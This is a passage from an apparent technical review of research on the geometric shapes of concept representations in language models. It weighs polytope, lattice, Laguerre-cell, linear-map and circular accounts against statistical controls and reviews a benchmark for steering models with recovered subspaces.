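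Park disputed the critics' reading of the emotions, however. The critics had expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions and took their plot to show a right angle instead. Park pointed out that the plot's axes came from sadness and from emotions as a whole, so it contained no information about a joy vector. When he estimated both vectors from the critics' own word lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68. Neither is close to a right angle by the standards of a 2,048-dimensional space, where 0.22 is about ten standard deviations from zero. The theory predicts a moderately positive cosine between joy and sadness, since both vectors should contain the vector for emotion in general. It doesn't predict a right angle in either case, because neither emotion is a kind of the other.

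The theory offers a way to steer in both directions even if opposites do not have opposite vectors, which the critics also worry would be impossible. Subtracting the sadness vector would indeed not amount to adding joy, but one can instead use the difference between the joy and sadness vectors. Adding this difference should favour joy over sadness, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

Park defended the simplices more modestly, describing the contribution as giving concept vectors a length, from which polytopes follow naturally. In theory, all the tokens of a category should project onto its corner, but he acknowledged that in practice they are "slightly dispersed". One could test this by measuring whether held-out words gather more tightly around each corner than random words do.

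The held-out test is the best evidence against the critics' stronger conclusion. If 100 random tokens determine a vector, another random token has an expected score of zero on it in any number of dimensions. High dimensionality therefore cannot explain why held-out members of real concepts averaged close to 1. The words for animals must share a component that most other words lack. The similarity between sibling concepts such as mammal and bird also disappeared after shuffling, which supports the same conclusion.

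A simplified calculation suggests that the test with separate samples mostly detects the same shared component, so it adds little independent evidence for the right angles. The calculation treats unrelated words as orthogonal unit vectors, uses plain means, and assumes that the child's list makes up half of the parent's. With complete lists, the cosine between the parent and the step to its child is exactly 0. With separate 70% samples, it is about −0.24, or about −0.16 if the child's list is a quarter of the parent's. Park and colleagues measured about −0.2 for their shuffled vectors. The cosine turns negative because averaging fewer unrelated words cancels less, which makes the parent's vector longer without changing its expected dot product with the child's.

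Real animal words share a component, so any 70% of them give nearly the same average, and the negative cosine nearly disappears. A right angle then requires only that the difference between mammals and other animals has no particular alignment with the animal vector, which is the default in 2,048 dimensions. The control therefore confirms that the concept vectors capture something real, but it adds little evidence that the right angles are a separate discovery.

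### How word co-occurrence produces the hierarchy

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose an explanation for why related words might share a component. Words that are close together in WordNet also tend to appear close together in text, and this alone may be enough to produce the geometry, without any special mechanism for hierarchy.

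They counted how often pairs of nouns occurred within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving more weight to closer pairs. For words i and j, they computed

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of the pair and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. M is 0 for a pair that occurs exactly as often as chance predicts and 0.67 for a pair that occurs twice as often, and it can never exceed 2. Nava and Wyart then averaged M over pairs of words separated by the same number of steps, d, in a tree they built from WordNet. The averages fell roughly exponentially:

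M ≈ 1.967 · e^(−1.235d)

Each extra step reduces M to about 29% of its previous value.

| Steps apart | M from the fitted curve | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.05 times |

Nava and Wyart also compared only pairs whose nearest common category was at the same depth in the tree, and M still fell with distance. They held depth constant because a more specific common category, such as "bird" rather than "organism", might alone explain why closely related words co-occur more often.

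These counts matter for geometry because word2vec, a method from 2013, learns word vectors from co-occurrence. The dot product of two word2vec vectors closely approximates the value of M for those words. If M depends only on distance in the tree, so do the dot products, and one can derive the arrangement of the vectors mathematically.

Nava and Wyart derive it in terms of principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Each component corresponds to an eigenvector of the matrix of dot products, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the variation it accounts for. They prove that, for a balanced tree in which M is positive and falls with distance, all words have the same sign in the largest component, so it does not separate the branches. They also prove that the leading components that separate its branches are ordered from coarse to fine, meaning a split high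 in the tree has at least as large an eigenvalue as a split lower down.

One of their examples is a tree of seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Entering the fitted values of M into a seven-by-seven matrix gives these four largest eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalue | What the component separates |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | nothing; all seven words have the same sign |
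| 2.71 | plants from animals |
| 1.80 | flower from tree |
| 1.80 | bird from fish |

The split between plants and animals comes before the finer ones because more words support it. Suppose every animal word has a plus sign and every plant word has a minus sign. Each animal word is close to the other animals and far from the plants, so the contributions from the animals outweigh those from the plants, which reinforces the split. The rest of the tree doesn't reinforce the split between bird and fish in this way, because "bird" and "fish" are equally far from any plant word and their contributions to it cancel.

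To test the theory, Nava and Wyart kept the 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma and that they could match to one WordNet meaning. From these they sampled up to 5,000 balanced trees of 15 words for each of 21 root words, including "organism" and "cognition". For each tree they compared the first k principal components predicted by the fitted curve with the first k components of the actual vectors. Their score is 1 if the two sets of components span the same subspace. A random subspace would score k/15 on average, or 0.27 for four components.

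They compared the results with two shuffled baselines. The first reassigned vectors among all the words in the vocabulary. The second, which was stricter, kept each tree's 15 vectors but moved them to random positions within the tree. Word2vec-style vectors computed from the Wikipedia counts and the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B scored well above both baselines. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 roots were available, and most of their trees still scored above the stricter baseline.

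The result also held for Gemma vectors that Nava and Wyart had centred but not whitened. The right angles that Park and colleagues found had disappeared under the same treatment. The coarse-to-fine order thus seems to depend less on the choice of coordinates than the right angles do, so it is more likely to be a fact about the model. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the match was still above the baselines but much weaker.

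Nava and Wyart then repeated the test for right angles on artificial vectors, which they built from the fitted curve without a language model. They followed the same procedure, including the separate 70% samples. The parent vectors were again nearly perpendicular to the steps to their children, while randomly chosen parents were not. Held-out members again scored higher than random words. The artificial vectors reproduced the overall pattern, but they had more scatter than Gemma's, and their right angles were only approximate even without noise.

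This challenges the functional interpretation more seriously than random categories do, because the artificial vectors pass the controls that random categories fail. Park and colleagues derive the right angles from the requirement that a concept vector change one concept without disturbing others. Nava and Wyart get nearly the same angles from vectors that nobody designed or trained for that purpose. They did build WordNet into those vectors, since the curve takes distance in the tree as its input. Their experiment establishes that any vectors whose similarity decreases with distance in the tree would pass the controls, whatever caused the decrease.

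Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their evidence supports the first half well but doesn't establish the second. They show that co-occurrence is enough to produce this kind of geometry, but not that it is the only cause in Gemma. Their theory covers word2vec-style vectors, and they leave open how to extend it to the training of transformers, the networks behind current language models. They also excluded ambiguous words, which a language model has to interpret from context. Gemma could have acquired the geometry from co-occurrence and still rely on it when choosing a word.

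The co-occurrence account is a reason to be cautious about off-target effects when assessing the dissertation's claim. The fitted curve describes averages, with every departure from WordNet distance treated as noise, but some departures are systematic. "Dog" presumably appears near "leash" more often than near "aardvark", although a leash is not an animal. If Gemma's vectors also reflect such associations, a vector estimated from animal words may partly represent topics associated with animals, and changing it could affect those topics too. The held-out test would not reveal this, because its comparison words come from the whole vocabulary and few of them relate to animals. Words such as "leash", "vet" and "zoo" would make a harder comparison.

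### Controls for any claimed shape

The dispute suggests five controls for any shape claimed for a concept, whether a polytope, a region or a curve. Two of them, shuffling the vectors and testing random categories, are closely related. Park noted in his reply that shuffling is equivalent to using random concepts with the same overlaps between their word lists. Shuffling is therefore the better control for a hierarchy, where one list contains another. Random categories are useful for shapes that involve no hierarchy. It is safest to draw their words directly from the vocabulary, because the critics had ChatGPT write their nonsense categories, and objects that a chatbot picks as unrelated may still have something in common, such as being familiar household things.

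The causal control needs some care at the output layer, where even a vector estimated from a nonsense list of words raises the scores of those words. A convincing test would measure the effect on words that were not used to estimate the vector, or on text that the model generates, and compare it with the effect of a random vector of the same length.

| Control | What to do | Result for the polytope account |
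|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the vectors among the words, keeping the lists unchanged | Passed with separate samples, but not with complete lists. |
| Random categories | Replace the concept's words with unrelated ones | Right angles and simplices still appear in the plots. |
| Untrained weights | Repeat the analysis on a randomly initialised model | Right angles and simplices still appear in the plots. |
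| Held-out members | Score members that were not used in the estimate, keeping all forms of a word together | Passed, though the split was by token, not by word. |
| Causal effect on output | Move activations along the shape and measure the change in held-out words or generated text | Tested only on the words behind the estimate. |

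## Testing which shape a concept has

Researchers have proposed several shapes for a concept, including a polytope, an intersection of half-spaces, a set of cells, a cloud of points and a curve. The choice matters for the dissertation's claim because each shape suggests a different manipulation. If "animal" is a region with a boundary, moving an activation across the boundary could remove the concept from it. If the days of the week lie on a curve, moving an activation in a straight line from Monday to Thursday takes it off the curve.

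### Convex regions

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors argued in his book *Conceptual Spaces* that natural concepts are convex regions of a space. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as it does in a disc but not in a crescent. If two shades are both red, every shade between them should also be red. This would be useful for unlearning if it also held in language models, because everything between a few known members of a concept would belong to the concept too.

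At the output layer, part of this convexity is guaranteed for any unembedding matrix, even a random one. A model's top choice is "dog" when "dog" has a higher score than every other token. At any point on the line segment between two activations, each token's score is a weighted average of its scores at the two ends. If "dog" has the highest score at both ends, it therefore has the highest score everywhere between them, which means that the region where "dog" is the top choice is convex.

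It does not hold for a category, because the activations that give some animal token the highest logit form a union of many convex regions, which can have gaps. Suppose a model has two dimensions and three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "dog", (−1, 0) for "robin" and (0, 0.5) for "rose".

| Activation | dog | robin | rose | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | dog |
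| (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | robin |
| (0, 1), the midpoint | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | rose |

This model's top-scoring word at the point halfway between two animals is a flower. "Rose" scores second at both ends and wins in the middle because the two animals' scores cancel there. If the activations for "animal" formed a convex region in a real model, that would be a finding about the model, whereas the region for "dog" is convex only because of how output layers work.

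### Laguerre cells

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, define a concept as one of these top-token regions and a category as a union of them. A Laguerre diagram divides a space among a set of centres, each of which has a weight. Every point belongs to the centre for which the squared distance minus the weight is smallest, and the points that belong to one centre are its cell. Ma and Wolfinger's theorem gives the token y the centre γ(y)/2 and the weight ‖γ(y)‖²/4 + b(y), where b(y) is a bias, a fixed number that some models add to each logit. Expanding the square gives

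‖λ − γ(y)/2‖² − ‖γ(y)‖²/4 − b(y) = ‖λ‖² − (λ·γ(y) + b(y))

The first term on the right is the same for every token, so the token with the highest logit has the smallest value. A Laguerre cell is therefore the region where one token has the highest logit. Every linear output layer has these cells even before training, so their existence is not evidence about meaning.

Ma and Wolfinger tested whether Laguerre cells describe categories better than other shapes do. They measured how well a linear classifier could separate two categories of WordNet words under three definitions of a concept: the whitened unembedding vectors from the polytope account, the final activations from the half-space account, and Laguerre cells. The table gives the classifier's average error over 500 random samples of words.

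| | Phi-2: animals or plants | Phi-2: events or cognition | Gemma-2-2B: animals or plants | Gemma-2-2B: events or cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened unembedding vectors | 12.1% | 21.3% | 8.7% | 21.8% |
| Final activations | 14.5% | 19.2% | 14.8% | 22.6% |
| Laguerre cells | 11.1% | 18.0% | 10.8% | 20.6% |

Laguerre cells did best in three of the four comparisons, and the whitened vectors did best in the fourth. When the researchers mixed the words of the two categories at random, the error rose to about 50% under every definition. The differences between the definitions were mostly one or two percentage points, while the standard deviation across samples was between two and six points. All the samples came from small pools of words (93 animals for Phi-2), so they overlapped heavily.

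The comparison is also weak evidence about shape, because the classifier received one point per word in all three cases. For the Laguerre version, Ma and Wolfinger lifted each cell's centre to a height equal to its squared length minus its weight. By their formulas, this height is −b(y), the negative of the token's output bias. Gemma-2-2B has no output bias, so the height is zero for every token and the lifted point contains only the unembedding vector multiplied by one half. On that model, the test seems to compare whitened vectors with unwhitened ones.

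They also tried to recover hierarchy from the cells. Their domination score for "animal" over "dog" is the difference between the two weights minus the squared distance between the two centres. They take a positive score to mean that the larger cell contains the smaller one. But the cells of a diagram never overlap, so no cell can contain another. Algebraically, the score is the amount by which "animal" beats "dog" at the centre of the cell for "dog". A cell's centre can lie outside the cell. In one dimension, for example, a token with vector 1 beats a token with vector 3 for all negative activations, although its centre is at 0.5.

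Even so, the score carries some information. Using it to identify members of the four categories gave an accuracy of 59% to 88% on Phi-2, against about 51% for a random baseline. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, accuracy was over 90% for animals and plants but only 45% for cognition, below the random baseline of 54%. Every word in a category counted as correct, whatever its depth, so this tested membership and not the levels within a hierarchy.

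### Half-spaces and the concept lattice

A cell belongs to a word, while a half-space can belong to a property such as "lays eggs". Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, gives each attribute m a direction d and a threshold τ. A thing with vector v has the attribute if

v·d ≥ τ

A concept is the region where all of its attributes hold at once, so a bird might be anything that has feathers, lays eggs and can fly. The region is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex, as Gärdenfors's thesis requires. Adding an attribute makes the region smaller and the concept more specific. A strict intersection can wrongly exclude members, as requiring "can fly" excludes penguins.

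The pairs of attribute sets and the things that satisfy them form a lattice, in which any two concepts have a most general concept below them both and a most specific concept above them both. Xiong proves that the thresholds produce such a lattice, but the proof works for any table of things and attributes, including a random one. As with the simplices in the polytope account, the structure exists whatever the model has learned, so the evidence has to come from how well the lattice matches real categories.

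Xiong took animals, plants, foods, events and cognitive concepts from WordNet and had GPT-4o list attributes and decide which concepts had them. To get a vector for each concept, Xiong averaged the concept's final-layer activations over all its names and their tokens, so names with several words, such as "German shepherd", could be included. A variant of linear discriminant analysis gave the direction for each attribute, and the threshold was halfway between the average projections of concepts with and without the attribute.

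On animals, the directions reached an F1 score (which penalizes both false positives and false negatives) of 83.2% in Gemma-7B, compared with 45.3% for random directions and 50.1% for a simpler method based on averages. The simpler method did better in LLaMA-3.1-8B, scoring 63.7% against 82.5% for the directions. Scores for events and cognition were lower, between 70% and 75% in all three models tested. Another language model supplied the answers counted as correct, so some of the agreement may come from associations that language models share.

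This is good evidence that a flat boundary can separate things with an attribute from things without it. It is weaker evidence that a concept is the intersection of the regions these boundaries define, because errors accumulate across attributes. If a concept had five attributes and the model got each one right 83% of the time independently, it would get all five right for only 39% of things.

Xiong tested the lattice more directly by using it to predict which concepts are kinds of others. The method gives a pair a high score if the concept has the attributes prominent in its proposed parent. On animals, this method reached an F1 of 77.1% in LLaMA-3.1-8B, ten points above a simpler method based on averages. But on plants in Mistral-7B, the method based on averages did better, with 60.5% against 57.1%.

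The examples of combined concepts are less convincing. The region below both "horse" and "zebra" should contain only things that are both. The top results were "horse", "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which is a zebra. For "dog" and "wolf", they were "dog", "hound", "puppy" and "terrier". The method seems to return words close to the first animal instead of words that fit both. It did better at finding more general concepts, returning "predator", "animal" and "canine" for "dog" and "wolf".

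### Linear maps between levels of a hierarchy

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* describes the relation between two levels, instead of the shape of one concept, with a linear map. The map goes from the activation for a child, such as "Osaka", to the representation of its parent, "Japan", at a later layer. The researchers estimated a separate map for each level and subject area by measuring how small changes in the child's activation affected the later layer. They then applied an approximate inverse of the map to each parent's representation, which gave a vector for "part of Japan" in the space of child activations. To classify a new child, they chose the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with the child's activation. The region of activations assigned to each parent is therefore convex, for the same reason that the region for "dog" is convex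 at the output.

The training data left out whole branches of each tree, which made the test harder than holding out individual words. For places, the researchers trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They used only relations that the model identified correctly in multiple-choice questions. The table gives the share of children assigned to the correct parent in Llama 3.1 8B.

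| | Average of the children | Linear classifier | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

The linear map outperformed the classifier, a support vector machine, in every area, even though the classifier had seen some of the test data. The map also works in the middle layers and with names that span several tokens, two cases that the polytope account cannot handle. Adding and subtracting the resulting vectors often changed the model's answer, though much less reliably for research topics and in the largest model tested.

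Performance peaked when the inverse map had a rank of about 150 to 250, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. One level of a hierarchy therefore takes up a small part of an activation, but far more than a single direction. This rank covers all the parents at a level together, so it is not the dimension of one concept.

A map trained on one subject area often still identified the right parent in another, but its vectors mostly no longer changed the answer. A shape that fits well enough to classify members may therefore be the wrong one for manipulating them. The researchers also claim that concepts are arranged similarly across areas. They compared the holes and clusters in the point clouds and found an average distance of 1.88 between two hierarchical areas, against 4.87 between a hierarchical area and a set of ordinary nouns. But the hierarchical points had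 passed through an inverted map, while the nouns were raw activations, so the processing could explain some of the difference.

### Gaussian regions and curves

Shafran and colleagues (2026) start from the activations that a model actually produces and look for groups among them. Their tool is a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that describes a cloud of points as a sum of several Gaussian distributions. Each Gaussian has a centre μ, a few directions in which its points mainly vary, collected in a matrix W, and some leftover noise Ψ:

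p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

Here πₖ is the share of points in group k. Under this account, a concept is a soft region, dense near the centre and thinner further out, resembling a thick affine subspace. Someone can manipulate the concept by moving an activation either from one centre to another or within a region along its local directions.

Ma and Wolfinger object that such a region is only an empirical cluster and lacks an exact geometric structure. Being empirical may be an advantage for manipulation, because a Gaussian fitted to real activations at least indicates where they normally lie. Laguerre cells have exact boundaries, but they fill the whole space, including points that no text produces.

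Curves are the clearest exception to convexity. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A circle suits a cyclic concept because it can put Sunday next to Monday and still keep the other days in order, which a straight line can't do.

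In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) measured how well the circle fits in newer models. They compared the distances between the seven activations with the number of steps between days around the week. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 in Gemma-31B and 0.77 in Qwen-27B. A circle needs only two dimensions, but the effective dimension of the seven points, which counts how many directions share the variation, was about 5 in both models. The maximum for seven points around their mean is 6. The circle is therefore prominent, but the days also differ in ways it doesn't describe.

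### Decoding the points between members

To tell the accounts apart, researchers can take the activations of two members of the concept, compute points on the line between them, and let the model continue from each point. The accounts predict different results at the midpoint.

| Account | Halfway between two members |
|---|---|
| Half-spaces, polytope or linear maps | Another point in the concept |
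| Laguerre cells | In the cell if both ends give the same token, otherwise open |
| Gaussian regions | Likely in the concept if both ends belong to the same Gaussian |
| Circle | Off the curve, and further off for days further apart |

If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where little distinguishes one day from another. A straight path from Monday to Thursday should therefore make the model unsure which day it is, while a path around the circle should pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

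At the output layer, the test needs random word pairs as a control. Suppose one activation gives "dog" a score of 10, another gives "robin" a score of 10, and all other scores are near zero. At the midpoint both words score 5, so the model still names an animal. But "dog" and "sandwich" would also both score 5, and they don't form a concept. A useful test would look at cases where a third word scores highest, as "rose" does in the example above, and check whether that word is an animal more often between two animals than between two random words.

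The outcome is more informative in a middle layer, because the activation still has to pass through nonlinear layers and one cannot calculate the result from the scores at the two ends. Ma and Wolfinger's Geometric Lens is a possible tool here. It runs a middle-layer activation through the remaining layers without using information from the other tokens. They tested it on prompts that mention two irrelevant cities before asking about a third. In Phi-2, the lens recovered "Berlin" from layer 20 in 49% of prompts, compared with 13% for Patchscopes, an earlier method. But for London in Gemma-2-9B, the lens succeeded in only 6%.

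None of the experiments above decodes the points between two members of a category. The closest work on curves is by Wurgaft and colleagues (2026). David and Fomin credit them with showing a causal link between the geometry of a curve and a model's behaviour, using steering that does not follow a straight line.

### Comparing points inside and outside the polytope

A polytope lies in an affine subspace. A triangle, for example, lies in a plane that extends beyond its sides. If activations in the plane have the same effect inside and outside the triangle, describing the concept as a polytope adds nothing to describing it as a plane. Of the accounts here, only the polytope account, read as a claim about which region a concept occupies, predicts that the effect changes at the triangle's edge.

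The six-token example, whose triangle has corners at dog, robin and trout, suggests that no such difference exists at the output layer. The table gives the total probability of the animal tokens for three activations in the triangle's plane.

| Activation | Position | Probability of an animal |
|---|---|---|
| (dog + robin + trout) / 3 | Centre of the triangle | 0.58 |
| dog | Corner | 0.61 |
| 2 × dog − robin | Outside | 0.74 |

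The probability rises steadily as the point moves out of the triangle, and the point outside is more strongly "animal" than any point inside. Softmax changes smoothly, so an abrupt change at the triangle's boundary could come only from the layers before the output. To look for one there, researchers would have to build the triangle from average activations in a middle layer, because whitening works only at the last layer.

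The comparison also has to allow for distance. Points outside a triangle tend to be further from its centre, and a model may behave strangely far from its usual activations whatever shape the concept has. A Gaussian region would produce the same gradual decline. Comparing points at equal distances on opposite sides of the centre avoids this problem. In an equilateral triangle whose corners are at distance 1 from the centre, the nearest point on each side is at distance 0.5. Moving 0.75 from the centre towards a corner therefore stays inside the triangle, while moving 0.75 in the opposite direction crosses a side. A Gaussian with the same centre gives both points the same density, even if it is stretched, so a consistent difference in the model's behaviour between them would favour the triangle.

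None of the published work described so far includes this comparison. Park and colleagues plotted where tokens fall but didn't compare the effects of activations inside and outside the polytope, and Ma and Wolfinger left causal interventions to future work. The result would matter for the dissertation's Task C, because a method that works with the plane alone would be simpler than one that also needs the positions of the corners.

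### Predicting where held-out members fall

The third test fits a shape to some members of a concept and checks whether the others fall where the shape predicts. Researchers have run several versions of it, including those using held-out words in the polytope account and unseen branches in the study of linear maps. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, which fitted about 260,000 regions across the layers of language and image models.

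Tang and colleagues' capsule is a cone around an axis, cut off at a minimum and a maximum distance from the origin. The axis is the average direction of the examples, and the cone's width and the two distances are set so that the capsule just includes all of them. The researchers fitted each capsule to 50 examples and tested it on 50 others, and 94.3% of the held-out examples fell inside.

That figure is weak support because almost any shape with so few limits would produce it. If 50 examples and one more come from the same source, the chance that the new one has the largest value on any fixed measurement is 1 in 51. A shape with one limit should therefore include about 98% of new examples, one with two limits about 96%, and one with three about 94%. These percentages are very close to the results, and the calculation does not depend on whether the examples share a meaning.

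| Shape | Limits set by the examples | Expected coverage | Actual coverage | Members among the points inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 1 | 0.98 | 0.975 | 0.578 |
| Ball | 1 | 0.98 | 0.970 | 0.568 |
| Band of distances from the origin | 2 | 0.96 | 0.962 | 0.514 |
| Capsule | 3 | 0.94 | 0.943 | 0.583 |
| Box | 2 per dimension | near 0 | 0.012 | 0.653 |

The final column scores each shape as if there were equal numbers of members and non-members, so 0.5 means that the shape does not distinguish them at all. The band covers more held-out members than the capsule but is nearly useless, because it also contains almost all the non-members. The capsule does slightly better, but its score of 0.583 still implies that about two thirds of non-members are inside it. The box excludes the most non-members, but it also excludes nearly all the members, because a new example falls outside the box if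 it exceeds any one of thousands of limits.

The kind of concept makes a large difference. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, capsules scored 0.786 for groups of related words but only 0.566 for categories of meaning labelled by human annotators. Groups of related words are easier because an activation contains a lot of information about which word it came from. The concepts that someone would want a model to forget are more like the labelled categories.

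A fair version of the third test therefore has to count both the non-members that fall inside a shape and the members that fall outside it. The linear maps have the best evidence by that standard, because they were tested on choosing among competing parents in branches held out from training. The polytope, taken literally, cannot pass the test because a new word's vector almost never falls inside it. Park and colleagues' result for held-out words supports the concept vector but doesn't favour any particular polytope.

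### When the prompt changes the shape

All these tests assume that a concept has one shape. David and Fomin challenged that assumption by giving models a rule that conflicted with what they had learned. For example, they might tell a model that the only valid order of the days begins with Wednesday and then Monday. They then asked which day comes a certain number of steps after another and recorded the activation at the prompt's last token, in a layer about three quarters of the way through the network. They averaged the activations over many questions to get one point per day and measured how well the points matched the normal order and the new one.

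| Model | Days: new order | Days: normal order | Months: new order | Months: normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

In the two larger models, the points followed the new order, with almost no trace of the normal one. Qwen-9B mostly kept the normal order for the days but not for the months. The new order also dominated in both larger models when the prompt only mentioned a day or asked for a short story, so the questions about order did not cause the effect.

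A rule could also change the kind of shape. When David and Fomin declared that the seven days formed a family tree, the circle disappeared and the points were arranged by depth in the tree, a change that relabelling a stored circle could not produce. The same happened with ordinary nouns such as "apple", "river" and "chair", which have no natural order.

To check whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced the activation for one day with the activation for another while the model was answering. In every trial with Gemma-31B, the answer changed to the day after the replacement day in whichever order was being used, new or normal. A random vector of the same length changed the answer to that day only as often as expected by chance.

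This shows that the model uses the identity of the day together with the order in force, but not that it uses the circle. The substitution replaced the entire activation, and David and Fomin acknowledge that they did not identify which direction carries the effect. The model might find the day in the prompt's list and read off the next one. Its mistakes are consistent with this. When it had to answer immediately, accuracy fell on questions about two or more steps, and Gemma-31B got 57% right over all step counts. When it worked through the list one step at a time, it got 100%. If the model could move around the new circle directly, longer moves should not have been so much harder.

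At the token for the day itself, the activations still followed the stored order of the normal week, and the new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. In an earlier experiment, C. F. Park and colleagues (not the team behind the polytope account) found that the normal week resisted change when models learned a new arrangement from examples. David and Fomin suggest that the results differ because they stated the rule outright and looked at a different part of the prompt.

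A claim about the shape of a concept therefore has to name the prompt and the token position as well as the model and the layer. A shape measured once, at the word "Monday" in ordinary prompts, may not be the one the model relies on when it answers, and an edit designed for the first shape may not change the second. The polytope of unembedding vectors avoids this problem only because those vectors are the same for every prompt, which also means that they cannot reflect anything a model works out from context.

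It is uncertain how far this extends to general concepts. David and Fomin studied relations among at most 31 items, mostly orders of seven or twelve, and they explicitly instructed the model to ignore its prior knowledge. Ordinary text rarely redefines a concept like "animal". A comparable test for a category would tell a model that whales are fish for the rest of the conversation, then measure whether the activation for "whale" moves from the activations for mammals to those for fish.

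## Steering a model with a recovered shape

A shape fitted to a concept's activations is useful for steering only if moving other activations into it changes what the model writes. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that can score any shape this way, provided one can draw random points from it. The paper compares 10 methods of recovering a concept's shape, which produce 5 kinds of geometry. The tests cover 6 concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years) and 4 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

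### From sentences to a score

The methods start from sentences that end with a member of the concept, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt". GPT-5 wrote 100 of these for each member. Appapogu and colleagues removed the last word from each sentence and ran the rest through the model. They recorded the activation at the final token, where the model is about to name the member, from one middle or late layer in each model.

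Half of the methods return an affine subspace. Its offset b is the mean of the recorded activations, and the columns of a matrix L give up to 16 directions in which the activations vary. A random point in the subspace is

s = Lz + b

where the coefficients in z come from a normal distribution with mean zero. A subspace has no edges, so the researchers chose the spread of z to keep as many points as possible within the range of lengths that ordinary activations have.

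The model then receives a general instruction that has nothing to do with the concept. While it answers, the researchers replace its activation h with a mixture:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

At α = 0 the activation does not change, and at α = 1 the sampled point replaces it completely. The researchers searched for the best α for each method and reduced it as the answer went on, so the sampled point had the most influence on the opening words.

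Thirty points and five instructions give 150 answers for each shape. Another language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, scores every answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. A diversity score, also from 0 to 2, measures how evenly the 150 answers cover the concept's members and categories, so a shape that only produces "dog" gets a low score.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the four, which is pulled toward the lowest score. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary mean of 1.63 but a harmonic mean of 1.14. A method that misses the concept therefore can't make up for it by keeping the model fluent.

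### Subspaces and single directions

| | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine subspaces (five methods) | 1.54–1.59 | 1.22–1.26 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.35–1.45 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Several sparse-autoencoder directions | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Single directions (two methods) | 0.68–1.04 | 0.60–0.74 | 0.78–1.10 | 1.02–1.14 |
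| Random samples around the mean | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

Affine subspaces scored higher than single directions on all four models. The method used to find the subspace made little difference. The five methods, which include principal components, linear probes and factor analysis, never differed by more than 0.10 on the same model. Scores varied much more between concepts and between subsets of the examples, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 to 0.50 on Llama-3.1-8B.

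The comparison puts single directions at a disadvantage. They have an offset of zero and a coefficient that is as likely to be negative as positive, so under the benchmark's sampling rule about half of their points lie on the side away from the concept. Someone steering with a direction would normally add a positive multiple of it, as in the "Long live the" experiment. Appapogu and colleagues also tried this and found that the answers were often limited to a few members of the concept, which lowers diversity. Single directions may therefore be better at producing the concept than their scores indicate, but worse at covering its full range of members.

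### How much the centre contributes

The random samples in the table above are a baseline. They scatter around the concept's mean in every direction of the activation space, ignoring the directions in L. On Gemma-3-1B this baseline scored 1.39, well above both single directions and not far below the subspaces. The recovered directions made the model mention the concept more reliably, with concept scores of 1.50 to 1.64 for the subspaces against 1.12 for the baseline. They did not make the answers more varied, since the baseline's diversity score of 1.53 was about the same as the subspaces' scores.

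A second comparison supports the same conclusion. When the researchers kept the directions in L but moved the offset to the origin, scores fell on all four models. On the small model, much of the gain therefore comes from knowing where the concept's centre is, which requires only averaging over examples. This is weak support for the dissertation's claim, which is about knowing a concept's structure.

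On the other three models, the random samples did much worse. Qwen-3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly produced garbled text, with fluency scores of 0.27 and 0.64. Gemma-3-27B remained fairly fluent, at 1.62, but seldom mentioned the concept. Appapogu and colleagues conclude that the recovered directions also matter in these models.

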